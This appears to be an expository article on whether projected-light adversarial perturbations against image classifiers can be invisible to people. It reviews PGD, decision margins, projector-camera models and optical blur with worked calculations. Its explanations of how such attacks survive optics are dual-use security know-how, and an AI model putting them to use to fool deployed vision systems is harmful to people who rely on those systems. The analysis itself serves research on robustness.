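# Can physical adversarial perturbations be made imperceptible to people? What light, lenses and eyes allow

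## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

An adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change to an image, or to the scene in front of a camera, that makes an image classifier give a wrong answer. In a digital file, the change can be too faint for anyone to see. Researchers have also made such changes in the physical world with printed paper, stickers and light. These changes have to pass through a lens and onto a sensor before they reach the classifier. In *Optical Adversarial Attack*, Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) used a low-cost projector to alter the look of real objects. They named the method OPAD and gave "no" as the short answer to whether they could make its perturbations unnoticeable.

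Their reason was that a digital perturbation only has to be large enough to change the label, while a projected one also has to overcome losses in the projector, the scene and the optics. Their answer concerns one method, and it leaves open whether the observer is a person in the room or a person looking at the photograph.

Other researchers are more optimistic about hiding physical perturbations. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) claim to have made such examples, though with a printer rather than projected light. In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) assign their own grades for stealthiness, rating OPAD "Medium" and three newer projector methods, including theirs, "High". They also concede that subtle perturbations rarely survive real camera capture.

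### How a perturbation misleads a classifier

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue, and a common 8-bit file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255. An image classifier is a program that turns this list into a label such as "stop sign" or "teddy". Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which apply a long series of simple arithmetic steps to the list. These steps use adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on labelled pictures. The network scores every label and outputs the one with the highest score.

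Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value within its allowed range. The altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. When they covered handwritten digits with random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, about half the images still received the correct label. But calculated perturbations with about a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation caused the network used to compute them to mislabel every image.

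Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to many tiny changes adding up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of all the numbers in an image. An attacker can raise each number that has a positive weight and lower each number that has a negative weight, all by the same tiny amount, so that every change raises the score. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If the attacker moves each one this way by 1/255 of the full range, the smallest step the file can store, the score rises by about 590 times the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave enough like one for the same method to work.

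The attacker still has to know which way to move each pixel. With access to the network's weights, this is a routine calculation. A number called the loss measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label, and the gradient of the loss lists, for each pixel value, how quickly the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. Goodfellow's group took a single step in the direction of the gradient's signs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the many-step version, projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one rule:

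next image = project(current image + step size × sign of the gradient)

Here, "project" means to move the image back to the nearest permitted one, and is unrelated to projectors. The program does this whenever a step leaves the set of permitted changes, then computes a new gradient and steps again. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker instead takes steps that lower the loss for that label. The main OPAD experiments used PGD to compute most of their perturbations, with the added condition that the projector must be able to produce the result.

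PGD searches for the most damaging change within a limit that the researcher sets beforehand. Because it does not search for the smallest change that works, a success at one limit does not show whether a fainter perturbation would also have worked.

### Distance to a wrong label

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each number in the file. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the surfaces between regions are called decision boundaries. The margin of an image is its distance to the nearest decision boundary, which depends on how distance is measured. This literature often uses two measures. The l2 norm of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the l-infinity norm is the size of the largest single pixel change, whether an increase or a decrease.

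An image of three grey pixels is enough to show the difference. Suppose the pixel values are 100, 120 and 80, and a classifier computes a score by doubling the first value, adding the second and subtracting twice the third. It labels the image "A" if the score is above 115 and "B" if it is below. This image scores 160, so it is labelled "A", and an attacker has to lower the score by 45 to reach the threshold.

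| Change to the three pixels | l2 norm | l-infinity norm | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10, −5, +10 | 15 | 10 | 115, on the boundary |
| −9, −9, +9 | 15.6 | 9 | 115, on the boundary |
| +9, +9, +9 | 15.6 | 9 | 169, still "A" |

The margin of this image is 15 in the l2 norm and 9 in the l-infinity norm, and a different change attains each. The l2 change is concentrated on the pixels with the largest weights, while the l-infinity change moves all three pixels equally. The change in the last row is the same size as the one above it in both norms, but it moves the image further from the boundary. It brightens all three pixels equally, which is also the simplest change a lamp can make to a scene.

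Both solutions follow from formulas in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) for classifiers with flat boundaries. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the DeepFool algorithm treats the boundary as flat near the current image, moves the image to that estimated boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It usually finds very small perturbations but is not guaranteed to find the smallest. The margin is at most the size of any successful perturbation, and may be smaller.

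A small norm also doesn't prove that people can't see a change. Mądry's group used the l-infinity norm as a stand-in for visual similarity and called for better measures. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the counterexample of slightly rotating a picture, which is almost invisible to people but large in these norms. The behavioural study in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that no pixel p-norm fits human perception.

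### From the projector to the camera and the eye

A digital attack adds the perturbation directly to the image file, but a projected perturbation is altered by the projector and the scene. The projector turns the picture's values into light, but the brightness is not proportional to the values. Its lens spreads each point slightly. The surface absorbs part of the light and reflects the rest according to its colour and texture, and the lamps and daylight already in the scene add more light.

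This mixture travels from the surface to both the camera and the eye. In the camera, a lens forms an image on a sensor, and the electronics convert the sensor's signal into pixel values and cut off anything too bright to record. The classifier receives only these values, and researchers who measure a perturbation in them are working in camera space. The eye receives light from the same surface, but usually from another position, through a different lens and with different sensitivities to colour, fine detail and flicker. Neither the camera nor the eye receives the pattern that the attacker sent to the projector, so the size of the change in the projector's file does not by itself determine what either one detects.

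The measured size of a perturbation also depends on which image counts as clean. Switching on a projector brightens the scene even if it shows plain grey. Gnanasambandam and colleagues therefore took the object under uniform projector light as their clean image, and limited how much the camera's picture could change when the adversarial pattern replaced that light. Han and colleagues also start from plain grey light. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the pattern, but the limit applies only to what the camera records, and it leaves out the brightening that a person in the room might notice when the projector comes on.

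### Unseen by whom?

"Imperceptible" can mean that a bystander looking at the scene does not see the change, or that an image reviewer looking at the camera's picture does not see it. A change can be visible to one and not the other. A change that arises inside the camera does not alter the scene, so a bystander cannot see it, but it may be obvious in the picture. Fine detail on an object can be visible to someone standing beside it but missing from a photograph taken across the street.

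"Imperceptible" is sometimes used loosely for changes that people see but think nothing of. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, shaped to resemble graffiti. Anyone could see the stickers, and the researchers relied on people to dismiss them as vandalism. Such a change is inconspicuous. Strictly, calling a change imperceptible makes the much stronger claim that observers under stated viewing conditions cannot detect it more often than chance. In *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) observe that digital attacks are mostly designed to be imperceptible and physical ones to be unsuspicious, and that "unsuspicious" has no agreed definition.

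The literature often conflates these meanings. In *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems*, a survey of attacks with light, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) call the methods highly invisible because people may mistake the light for a natural effect. They also acknowledge that people easily see most physical perturbations but are not alarmed by them.

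Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had already separated these cases in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They prefer "indistinguishable" for the strict one because it draws attention to the comparison with a starting point. A reviewer who sees the clean and altered pictures side by side can spot the change more easily than a bystander who never saw the object under ordinary light. They also doubt that every attacker needs to hide. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop or re-film it to get past an automatic copyright filter, and viewers will put up with the obvious change because they want to watch the fight. Whether light can stay unseen is therefore a narrower question than whether an attack with light is dangerous.

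### Why a faint change in a file may not stay faint in a scene

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, were the first to test whether faint perturbations still fool a classifier after being photographed. They printed altered images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone. Many still fooled the classifier, though the perturbations had not been adjusted for the printer or the camera. Others did not, and the researchers pointed to the loss of control over individual pixels. A perturbation may depend on a precise arrangement of pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb.

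The camera must also register the change. A step of 1/255 is exact in a file, but on a real surface a difference that small can be lost to the sensor's imperfections, which is why Eykholt and colleagues speak of physical limits on imperceptibility that depend on the sensing hardware. Lenses also remove fine patterns. The attack in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) uses a sticker on the camera lens and can produce only blurry dots, without the fine texture typical of digital perturbations. If the camera's distance changes, so does the pattern of pixels in the picture, and *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reports that this severely disrupts most attacks.

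Xu and colleagues measured how much of a perturbation's effect is lost in printing and photographing. Their classifier labelled five of six clean photographs correctly, both as files and after printing and photographing. They then ran PGD with a limit of 4/255 on the change to each pixel value. The classifier labelled none of the six altered files correctly, but it labelled three correctly after they were printed and photographed. When the researchers instead used photographs of each printout to guide the next step of the calculation, the classifier labelled none of the printed images correctly at the same limit. This result is a real objection to the view that physical perturbations must be strong, but it rests on six images and one classifier, and the limit applied to the file sent to the printer, not to the ink on the paper. The researchers relied on sample pictures to support their description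 of the changes as "imperceptible".

An attacker who cannot recover the loss by better calculation has to make the change stronger or coarser. How much more visible this makes it depends on where the loss occurs. If the projector weakens a pattern before it reaches the surface, the attacker can send a stronger pattern, provided the projector has power to spare, and the surface will look as the attacker first intended. If the camera's lens halves the pattern's contrast after it has left the surface, then the surface, which is what a bystander looks at, must carry twice the contrast that must reach the classifier. Even then the pattern may still be invisible, because the eye cannot detect contrast below certain thresholds.

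Several kinds of evidence bear on OPAD's "no". Geometry can give the smallest perturbation needed to fool a simple classifier when the light source is known, and optical calculations can give the share of a pattern's contrast that a lens passes. Projector experiments show which perturbation strengths worked on particular objects in particular rooms, but comparing them with digital results requires perturbation distances on a common scale. Only tests with people can establish that a change is imperceptible. Other experiments exploit differences between the camera and the eye by altering the image within the camera's optics, flickering a light faster than people can follow, or using near-infrared light, which people cannot see.

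## Theory: the smallest perturbation that light can deliver

Gnanasambandam and colleagues base their answer of "no" on the geometry of a linear classifier, which picks one of two labels by the sign of a weighted sum of the pixel values. There is an exact formula for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The same algebra gives the new minimum when a projector has to deliver the perturbation.

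### The minimum in a digital file

Let g0 be the pixel values of the clean image and θ the weights. The score θᵀg0 is the sum of each weight times its pixel value. If an attacker adds a perturbation η to the image, the score changes by θᵀη. The image reaches the decision boundary when this change cancels the original score.

For the l2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far a small η can move the score: the size of θᵀη never exceeds ‖θ‖₂ × ‖η‖₂, the product of the two l2 norms. The attacker therefore needs an l2 change of at least

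|θᵀg0| / ‖θ‖₂

and achieves it by changing each pixel value in proportion to its weight.

For the l-infinity norm, suppose that no pixel value moves by more than t. Each product then changes by at most t times the size of its weight, and the score changes by at most t × ‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the weights with their signs dropped. The smallest l-infinity change is

|θᵀg0| / ‖θ‖₁

and the attacker achieves it by moving every pixel value by the full t, up or down according to the sign of its weight.

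If the classifier switches labels at a score other than zero, the gap between the score and that threshold replaces θᵀg0. The three-pixel image in the previous section had weights of 2, 1 and −2 and a gap of 45, so the formulas give 45/3 = 15 and 45/5 = 9.

With more than two labels, the same formulas apply to each wrong label, using the differences between its score and weights and those of the correct label. The margin is the smallest of the results. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label needs a perturbation at least as large as the margin, and it may have to be much larger because that label may not be the nearest. All the reported OPAD attacks aimed at a chosen label, so they may have needed larger perturbations than attacks that accept any wrong label.

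### What happens between the projector's file and the camera's

Gnanasambandam and colleagues describe the whole path from the projector's file to the camera's picture with one equation:

g = V M(f) + b

Here f is the pattern sent to the projector, with red, green and blue values between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and g is the picture the camera records. M is the projector's response, a curve for each colour that converts the values in f into brightness, and it stays the same from scene to scene.

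The colour-mixing matrix V describes what the surface and the camera do to the light. At each pixel, it is a 3 by 3 matrix whose entries give the rise in the camera's red, green or blue value for each unit of red, green or blue light from the projector. It includes entries that pair different colours because pure green light from a projector, for example, usually also registers a little in a camera's red channel. The last term, b, is what the camera records from the lamps and daylight already in the scene.

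With the uniform projector pattern f0, the clean image is g0 = V M(f0) + b. If the attacker adds a pattern δ to f0, the camera's picture changes by

η = V [M(f0 + δ) − M(f0)]

The background light b cancels out of this difference, so a brighter room does not weaken the perturbation in camera space as long as V stays fixed. In practice, bright background light can weaken it by pushing pixels to the top of the camera's range, or by causing the camera to shorten its exposure, which lowers every entry of V.

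### The feasible set

A projector's output ranges from no light to its maximum, so each value of f0 + δ has to stay between 0 and 1. The feasible set Ω contains every camera-space change η that the projector can produce within those limits.

At a single pixel, the permitted red, green and blue values fill a cube. The curves in M stretch or squeeze the cube along each axis into a rectangular box. V then tilts and stretches that box into a slanted one. Each pixel has its own slanted box, and Ω is the set of all ways to choose one point from each.

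In an outdoor test with a metal stop sign, Gnanasambandam and colleagues projected a uniform grey of 140/255 as their starting pattern. Suppose, for simplicity, that the projector's brightness is proportional to the value in its file, that the colours do not mix, and that each camera value changes a fifth as much as the projector's value. Each camera value can then fall by up to 28/255 or rise by up to 23/255. Any perturbation within those limits at every pixel is feasible.

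In practice, Ω is even smaller, because the researchers used only a middle part of the projector's range. Near the top, a small change in the file produces a large change in brightness, and near the bottom, the calculation from camera values back to projector values becomes unstable.

Some surfaces shrink Ω much more. The volume of the slanted box at a pixel is the volume of the rectangular box multiplied by the size of V's determinant, a single number computed from the nine entries. When the determinant is close to zero the box is nearly flat, and there is at least one combination of red, green and blue that the projector can hardly change. Gnanasambandam and colleagues give saturated and reflective objects as the hard cases:

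- On a bright red shirt, the camera's red value is already close to its maximum. More red light cannot raise it, and if the shirt sends far more red light than the camera can record, slightly less will not lower it either.
- An apple is difficult because it reflects the light. A glossy surface sends much of the projector's light off in one direction, as a mirror does. A camera outside that direction receives little of it, so the entries of V are small. A camera in its path records a highlight that may saturate.

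The researchers list fabric and rough surfaces, which scatter light more evenly, as easy targets. They also propose using the geometry for defence, by lighting a scene so that the features a classifier depends on are already near saturation.

A flat box does not always protect an object. If the classifier gives hardly any weight to the colour combination that the projector cannot change, the attacker loses almost nothing. The smallest perturbation therefore depends on both the size of Ω and how it lies relative to θ.

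### An example with two pixel values

In a simple example, an image has two pixel values, both at 0.5 of the full range, and a classifier has weights θ = (0.6, 0.8). The weighted sum is 0.70. If the classifier switches labels at 0.65, the attacker has to lower the sum by 0.05. The l2 norm of the weights is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the digital minimum is 0.05/1 = 0.05. The attacker reaches it by lowering the first value by 0.03 and the second by 0.04.

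Light may not be able to make both changes. The table gives the smallest l2 change in camera space under different limits.

| What the light can change | Change to first value | Change to second value | Smallest l2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values, freely | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| The second by at most 0.02 | −0.057 | −0.02 | 0.060 |
| Only the first | −0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Only the first, by at most 0.06 | – | – | No attack exists |

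In the second row, the part of the score change that the second value cannot provide has to come from the first, which must move further to provide it because its weight is smaller. In the third row, the first value has to close the gap alone, which takes a change of 0.05/0.6 = 0.083. In the last row, moving the first value by the permitted 0.06 lowers the score by only 0.036, so the label stays the same however the attacker calculates the pattern.

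Now suppose that the light can change only the first value, and that the path from projector to camera passes a quarter of the amplitude. The camera-space change still has to be 0.083, so the projector has to send a change of 0.33. A projector resting at 0.5 can do this, because it can change its output by up to 0.5. If the path passed only a tenth of the amplitude, the projector would have to send a change of 0.83, which is beyond its range. The attack is therefore possible only if the path passes at least a sixth. The loss uses up projector range, but it doesn't increase the change that the camera has to record.

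OPAD's algorithm takes a step of an ordinary attack such as PGD in camera space, converts the resulting picture back into a projector pattern, clips any value outside the permitted range, and calculates what the camera would then record. The result is always feasible, but the algorithm does not compute the minima above. Where V mixes colours, the result is not always the feasible picture closest to the one produced by the attack step, so the algorithm can miss the smallest perturbation in Ω.

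### When neighbouring pixels have to change together

The equation treats every pixel separately, but blur in the projector and camera can make neighbouring pixels affect each other. In many of their experiments, Gnanasambandam and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over blocks of pixels and gave every pixel in a block the same update. With blocks of 8 by 8, the attacker can set 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 values in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, instead of 150,528.

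Mathematicians call a set of changes like this a subspace: adding two blocky patterns, or scaling one, always gives another blocky pattern. For any subspace S, the smallest l2 change for a linear classifier is

|θᵀg0| / ‖P_S θ‖₂

where P_S θ is the part of the weight list that lies in S. In the two-pixel example, an attacker who could change only the first value kept only the 0.6 from the weights (0.6, 0.8), and the minimum rose from 0.05/1 to 0.05/0.6.

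Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated the size of this part for a random subspace. Suppose the image has d values and the subspace has m dimensions, so the attacker can set m numbers independently. On average, the subspace captures m/d of the squared length of θ, or about √(m/d) of its length. Dividing by this smaller length raises the minimum by a factor of about √(d/m). For a random subspace with as many dimensions as the 8 by 8 blocks allow, the factor is √(150,528/2,352) = √64 = 8.

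The theorem also limits how much the factor can differ from this value. For a linear classifier with 1,000 labels and a random subspace of 2,352 dimensions, the factor is between 7.5 and 8.6 with a probability of at least 97%. If the attacker can only make a single random pattern stronger or weaker, m is 1 and the factor is about √d, or 388 for this picture size. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same √d growth for several kinds of random noise, which explains why classifiers can tolerate heavy noise and still fail under a faint calculated change.

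Fawzi and colleagues extended the theorem to the curved decision boundaries of neural networks, provided the boundary curves gently. At m/d = 1/64, their condition requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be more than 300 times the margin. They could not measure the curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they tested the theorem's prediction. For each of 1,000 images, they drew a random subspace, searched it for the smallest perturbation that changed the label, and divided its size by that of the unrestricted minimum. The predicted ratio at m/d = 1/64 is 8, and for two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the measured ratio averaged 1.03 times that. The theorem is therefore a good guide for real networks when the subspace is random.

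The factor also depends on the norm and on the kind of restriction. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) let PGD change only a random selection of pixel values in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Under an l2 limit, the success rate depended on the limit multiplied by √(m/d), so the limit needed for a given success rate grew as √(d/m), in line with Fawzi's rule. Under an l-infinity limit, the success rate depended on the limit multiplied by m/d, so the limit needed grew as d/m. This difference follows from the formula for the l-infinity minimum, because every pixel value contributes its full weight to ‖θ‖₁, and losing three quarters of the values at random removes about three quarters of the sum. If saturation removed that many values at random from a scene, the l2 minimum would double and the l-infinity minimum would quadruple.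 In the experiments, however, the success rate dropped sharply only when PGD could change less than about a tenth of the values.

Under the l-infinity norm, blocks work differently from a random selection of pixels because every pixel still moves. But the pixels in a block have to move together, and 64 independent random weights add up to only about 8 times the typical size of one. With random weights, 8 by 8 blocks therefore raise the minimum perturbation by a factor of about 8 in either norm.

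### Why real classifiers may lose less

The weights of a trained classifier are not random. For a neural network, the gradient at a given image takes the place of θ, and neighbouring entries of that gradient can be related. For blocks, P_S θ is the gradient with each entry replaced by the average of its block. If all the entries in a block are equal, averaging changes nothing and the minimum does not rise. If they are independent, averaging 64 of them shrinks their typical size to an eighth, which gives the factor of 8. If they alternate between plus and minus in a chessboard pattern, the averages are zero, and light that is uniform within each block cannot change a linear classifier's score.

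Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, give lower bounds on an attacker's success that rise with the alignment between the subspace and the gradient. A random subspace has an alignment of about √(m/d), which agrees with the result from Fawzi's group. A subspace built from directions that many images' gradients share can be far better aligned with few dimensions. If the subspace is at right angles to the gradient, the attacker cannot use it to approach the boundary.

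For blocks, the alignment equals the cosine similarity between the gradient and its block-averaged version, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The minimum perturbation is divided by this similarity, so a value of one half would double it. *Prior Convictions* (2018) measures the similarity on 5,000 ImageNet images with square tiles of different sizes. The paper's attack also relies on neighbouring gradient entries tending to have similar values, which helps it estimate a gradient it cannot compute directly.

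Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) measured this more directly in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, though for smooth patterns instead of blocks. They described images by spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles a pattern has across the picture. Broad gradients of brightness have low frequencies and fine texture has high ones. They ran an attack that tries to keep the perturbation small, first with all frequencies and then with only the lowest. They report the mean squared error, and its square root gives the rise in the l2 norm.

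| Values the attacker can set | Rise predicted for a random subspace | Measured rise in l2 norm | Images mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2,352 | 8 | 1.6 | 100% |
| 588 | 16 | 2.4 | 95.5% |
| 147 | 32 | 2.4 | 56% |

The second row has as many free values as the 8 by 8 blocks, and the perturbation grew by a factor of 1.6 instead of 8. Blocks have sharp edges that smooth patterns lack, so 1.6 is only a rough estimate of how much OPAD's blocks increase the perturbation. The last row is harder to interpret because the attack failed on almost half the images.

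In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) restricted the DeepFool algorithm to one band of spatial frequencies at a time and measured the margin in each band, meaning how large a change was needed to alter the network's classification. For a network trained on ImageNet, the margin was small at low frequencies and large at high ones. When they swapped the low and high frequencies in the training pictures and trained networks on the result, the small margins largely moved to the high end. The pattern therefore comes at least in large part from the training data, not only from the network's design. It disappeared along random directions, each of which mixes all frequencies. That explains how Fawzi's theorem can be accurate for random subspaces and still overestimate the change needed in smooth ones.

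This helps an attacker with a blurry projector, because the patterns that survive blur best are also those to which the network is most sensitive. But it does not hold for every classifier. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found nearly even margins across frequencies for CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures only 32 pixels wide. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, reports that PGD attacks with a limit of 8/255 were highly effective whether restricted to low frequencies or to high ones. Because the limit was fixed, the test does not give the smallest perturbation in each band. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) examines which frequencies PGD uses when nothing restricts it. Middle frequencies stood out more for a standard vision transformer, a newer type of network, than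 for the two other models compared. How much of an attack survives blur may therefore depend on the model.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, compared the success rates of different perturbations under the same l-infinity limit. Against a network with ordinary training, low-frequency perturbations succeeded more often than those restricted to other selections of the same number of frequency components, but less often than unrestricted ones. They beat unrestricted perturbations mainly against networks that had trained on adversarial pictures as a defence. So a restriction to smooth patterns still lowers the attacker's success rate on an ordinary network, though by much less than a random restriction would.

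### Does the geometry justify OPAD's "no"?

Gnanasambandam and colleagues answer "no" because of losses in the projector and the scene, and they also mention diffraction and defocus as obstacles. They conclude that if the feasible set is small, the attacker has "no choice but to increase the perturbation strength".

"Strength" can mean the change in the projector's file or the change in the camera's picture, and the argument works differently for each. Losses between the two force the attacker to send a stronger pattern. In camera space, the minimum over Ω cannot be smaller than the digital minimum, because the attacker has fewer options. But if Ω contains the smallest digital perturbation, the two minima are equal. In that case, the projector compensates for the losses, and the camera records the same change a digital attacker would have made.

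For faint perturbations, this condition may be easy to meet. Xu and colleagues' digital attack worked with a limit of 4/255. Starting from OPAD's grey of 140/255, a projector can raise each value by up to 115/255. If the camera's response is proportional, colours do not mix, and each camera value changes by at least 3.5% as much as the projector's, the projector can change every camera value by 4/255 in either direction. This calculation leaves out saturation, blur and the narrower range that OPAD actually uses, but it shows that a dull, dark surface alone is not enough to raise the camera-space minimum.

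The equation also omits sensor noise, but this has little effect on the minimum for a linear classifier. If each pixel value varies independently between photographs with a standard deviation of σ, the score varies with a standard deviation of σ‖θ‖₂. To succeed in 95% of photographs, the attacker must push the image an extra l2 distance of about 1.6σ past the boundary. The noise has an l2 norm of about 388σ in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, but nearly all of it cancels in the weighted sum that gives the score. Errors in the estimates of V and M can do more harm because they may shift whole regions of the picture in the same direction.

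Where Ω excludes the digital minimum, the argument holds and the camera-space change has to grow, but the linear analysis doesn't give a general figure for how much. In the two-pixel example, the restrictions raised the minimum by a fifth or by two thirds, or made an attack impossible. Diffraction and defocus could also raise it. OPAD mentions them in its argument, but the equation cannot represent light that spreads from one pixel to the next, because V acts on each pixel separately.

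Even a proven rise in the size of the smallest successful perturbation would not settle whether people can see it, because the argument contains no threshold for human vision. To show that every successful perturbation is visible, Gnanasambandam and colleagues would have to show that the smallest one exceeds what an observer can detect. They show only that optics can make it larger. Elsewhere in the paper, they call OPAD's perturbations "minimally perceptible", which fits this weaker claim better than a flat "no".

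Some digital perturbations could grow considerably before people noticed them. Fawzi and colleagues remark that a tenfold increase "might still not be perceptible" in complex images. They restricted a perturbation to combinations of a few printed words, scattered across a picture at different sizes. For a random subspace of that size, their rule predicts that the perturbation grows about 15-fold. The network mislabelled the altered picture, which they describe as clearly indistinguishable from the original. Guo and colleagues also call their low-frequency perturbations imperceptible. Both groups judged this by inspecting digital pictures themselves and did not test observers.

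The norm can also understate how visible a change is. Sharma and colleagues judged that, at an l-infinity limit of 16/255, low-frequency perturbations were visible and unrestricted ones were not. An attacker who switches to smooth patterns to get through blurry optics may therefore produce a more noticeable change even if the norm hardly rises.

Dark surfaces raise a similar problem for the attacker, because visibility depends largely on relative differences in brightness. If the camera's values are proportional to the light it receives, a change of 4/255 is 2% of the light from a surface recorded at 200/255, but 8% of the light from one recorded at 50/255. The minimum perturbation in camera space may be the same for both surfaces, but a bystander would see four times the contrast on the darker one. With the same camera settings, the projector also has to send four times the change in light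 to the darker surface, because that surface reflects only a quarter as much.

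## Optical calculation: diffraction, defocus and resolution

Gnanasambandam and colleagues name diffraction and out-of-focus blur among the limits on a projected perturbation, but they do not calculate either. Both effects spread the light from each point of a scene over a small patch of the sensor, which weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones. Standard optical formulas give the size of this loss. How much the loss matters depends on the finest pattern the classifier could receive without the blur.

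### Contrast and the modulation transfer function

Optical engineers describe blur with striped test patterns whose brightness rises and falls smoothly. The contrast of the stripes is

(brightest − darkest) / (brightest + darkest)

If the brightness of an object varies between 90 and 110 units, its contrast is 10%. If a lens spreads the light so that the image varies only between 95 and 105, the contrast falls to 5%, and the lens has passed half the original contrast. The modulation transfer function (MTF) is this fraction at each spatial frequency. On a sensor, engineers measure spatial frequency in cycles per millimetre instead of cycles across the picture.

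One curve is enough because any picture, including an adversarial pattern, is a sum of smooth stripes of different widths, directions and strengths. The textbook chapter *MTF in Optical Systems* adds that when light passes through several stages, the fractions multiply. If a projector passes 80% of a pattern's contrast and a camera lens then passes 50%, 40% remains. The rule holds if each stage responds in proportion to the light and blurs every part of the picture equally. Real lenses blur some parts more than others, so engineers apply the rule to one region at a time.

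### Diffraction

Light waves spread when they pass through an opening. Even a perfect lens therefore turns a point of light into a small bright disc with faint rings around it, known as the Airy disk. Imatest's *diffraction and optimum aperture*, a guide from a maker of camera-testing software, gives its radius, measured to the first dark ring, as

1.22 λN

where λ is the wavelength of the light and N is the f-number, the focal length of the lens divided by the diameter of its opening. A smaller opening has a larger f-number and produces more diffraction blur.

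No contrast passes above a cutoff frequency of 1/(λN). Below it, a perfect lens with a circular opening passes

MTF = (2/π) × [arccos(u) − u√(1 − u²)]

where u is the pattern's frequency as a fraction of the cutoff. At 1% of the cutoff the lens loses only about 1.3% of the contrast, and at 40% of the cutoff it loses half. SPIE's *Diffraction MTF*, published by a society for optical engineers, describes this curve as an upper limit, because any imperfection in the lens lowers it.

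### Defocus

A lens focuses sharply at one distance. Light from a point at any other distance converges in front of the sensor or behind it, and spreads over a disc called the blur circle. For a simple thin lens, its diameter on the sensor is

c = (f²/N) × |d − s| / (d(s − f))

where f is the focal length, s is the distance on which the lens is focused, and d is the distance of the object. The same blur measured on the object is easier to picture: its diameter is the width of the lens opening multiplied by |d − s|/s. If a lens with an 18 mm opening focuses at 2 m, it blurs an object 20 cm further away over discs about 1.8 mm wide.

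For an evenly bright disc, the fraction of contrast that survives at frequency ν is the size of

2J₁(πcν) / (πcν)

J₁ is a Bessel function, which oscillates like a fading wave. The expression first reaches zero when cν is about 1.22. At slightly higher frequencies it is negative, so light and dark stripes change places. *Image Quality* (Juergens, 2016), a university course on lens design, illustrates this contrast reversal. For an attacker, reversal can be worse than losing the pattern, because the reversed stripes move pixel values in the wrong direction and push the image away from the decision boundary.

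### A worked example for one camera

Gnanasambandam and colleagues used a Canon T6i, which has a sensor 22.3 mm wide with pixels about 3.7 µm apart. The following calculation uses those dimensions and assumes a 50 mm lens at f/2.8, green light of 550 nm, focus at 2 m, and an object at 2.2 m.

- **Diffraction cutoff:** 1/(0.00055 mm × 2.8) = 649 cycles/mm.
- **Airy radius:** 1.22 × 0.55 µm × 2.8 = 1.9 µm, so the disk is about as wide as one pixel.
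- **Pixel limit:** recording a cycle takes at least two pixels, so the sensor's limit is 1/(2 × 0.0037 mm) = 135 cycles/mm.
- **Blur circle:** (50²/2.8) × 200/(2,200 × 1,950) = 0.042 mm, or 42 µm, which is about 11 pixels.
- **First zero of the defocus MTF:** 1.22/0.0416 mm = 29 cycles/mm.

Defocus therefore removes detail well before diffraction or the pixels do. But a classifier rarely receives the full-resolution image. The sensor is about 6,000 pixels wide, and many networks take an input only 224 pixels wide. If software shrinks the whole frame to that width, the finest remaining pattern has a frequency of 224/(2 × 22.3 mm), or about 5 cycles/mm on the sensor. The table shows how much contrast remains at the finest frequency the classifier can receive, for several ways of preparing its input.

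| What fills the 224 pixels | Finest frequency on the sensor | Diffraction passes | Defocus passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole frame | 5 cycles/mm | 99% | 95% |
| The central square of the frame | 7.5 cycles/mm | 98% | 88% |
| An object 30 cm wide, cut out and reduced | 16 cycles/mm | 97% | 54% |
| A small crop at full resolution | 135 cycles/mm | 74% | Under 3% |

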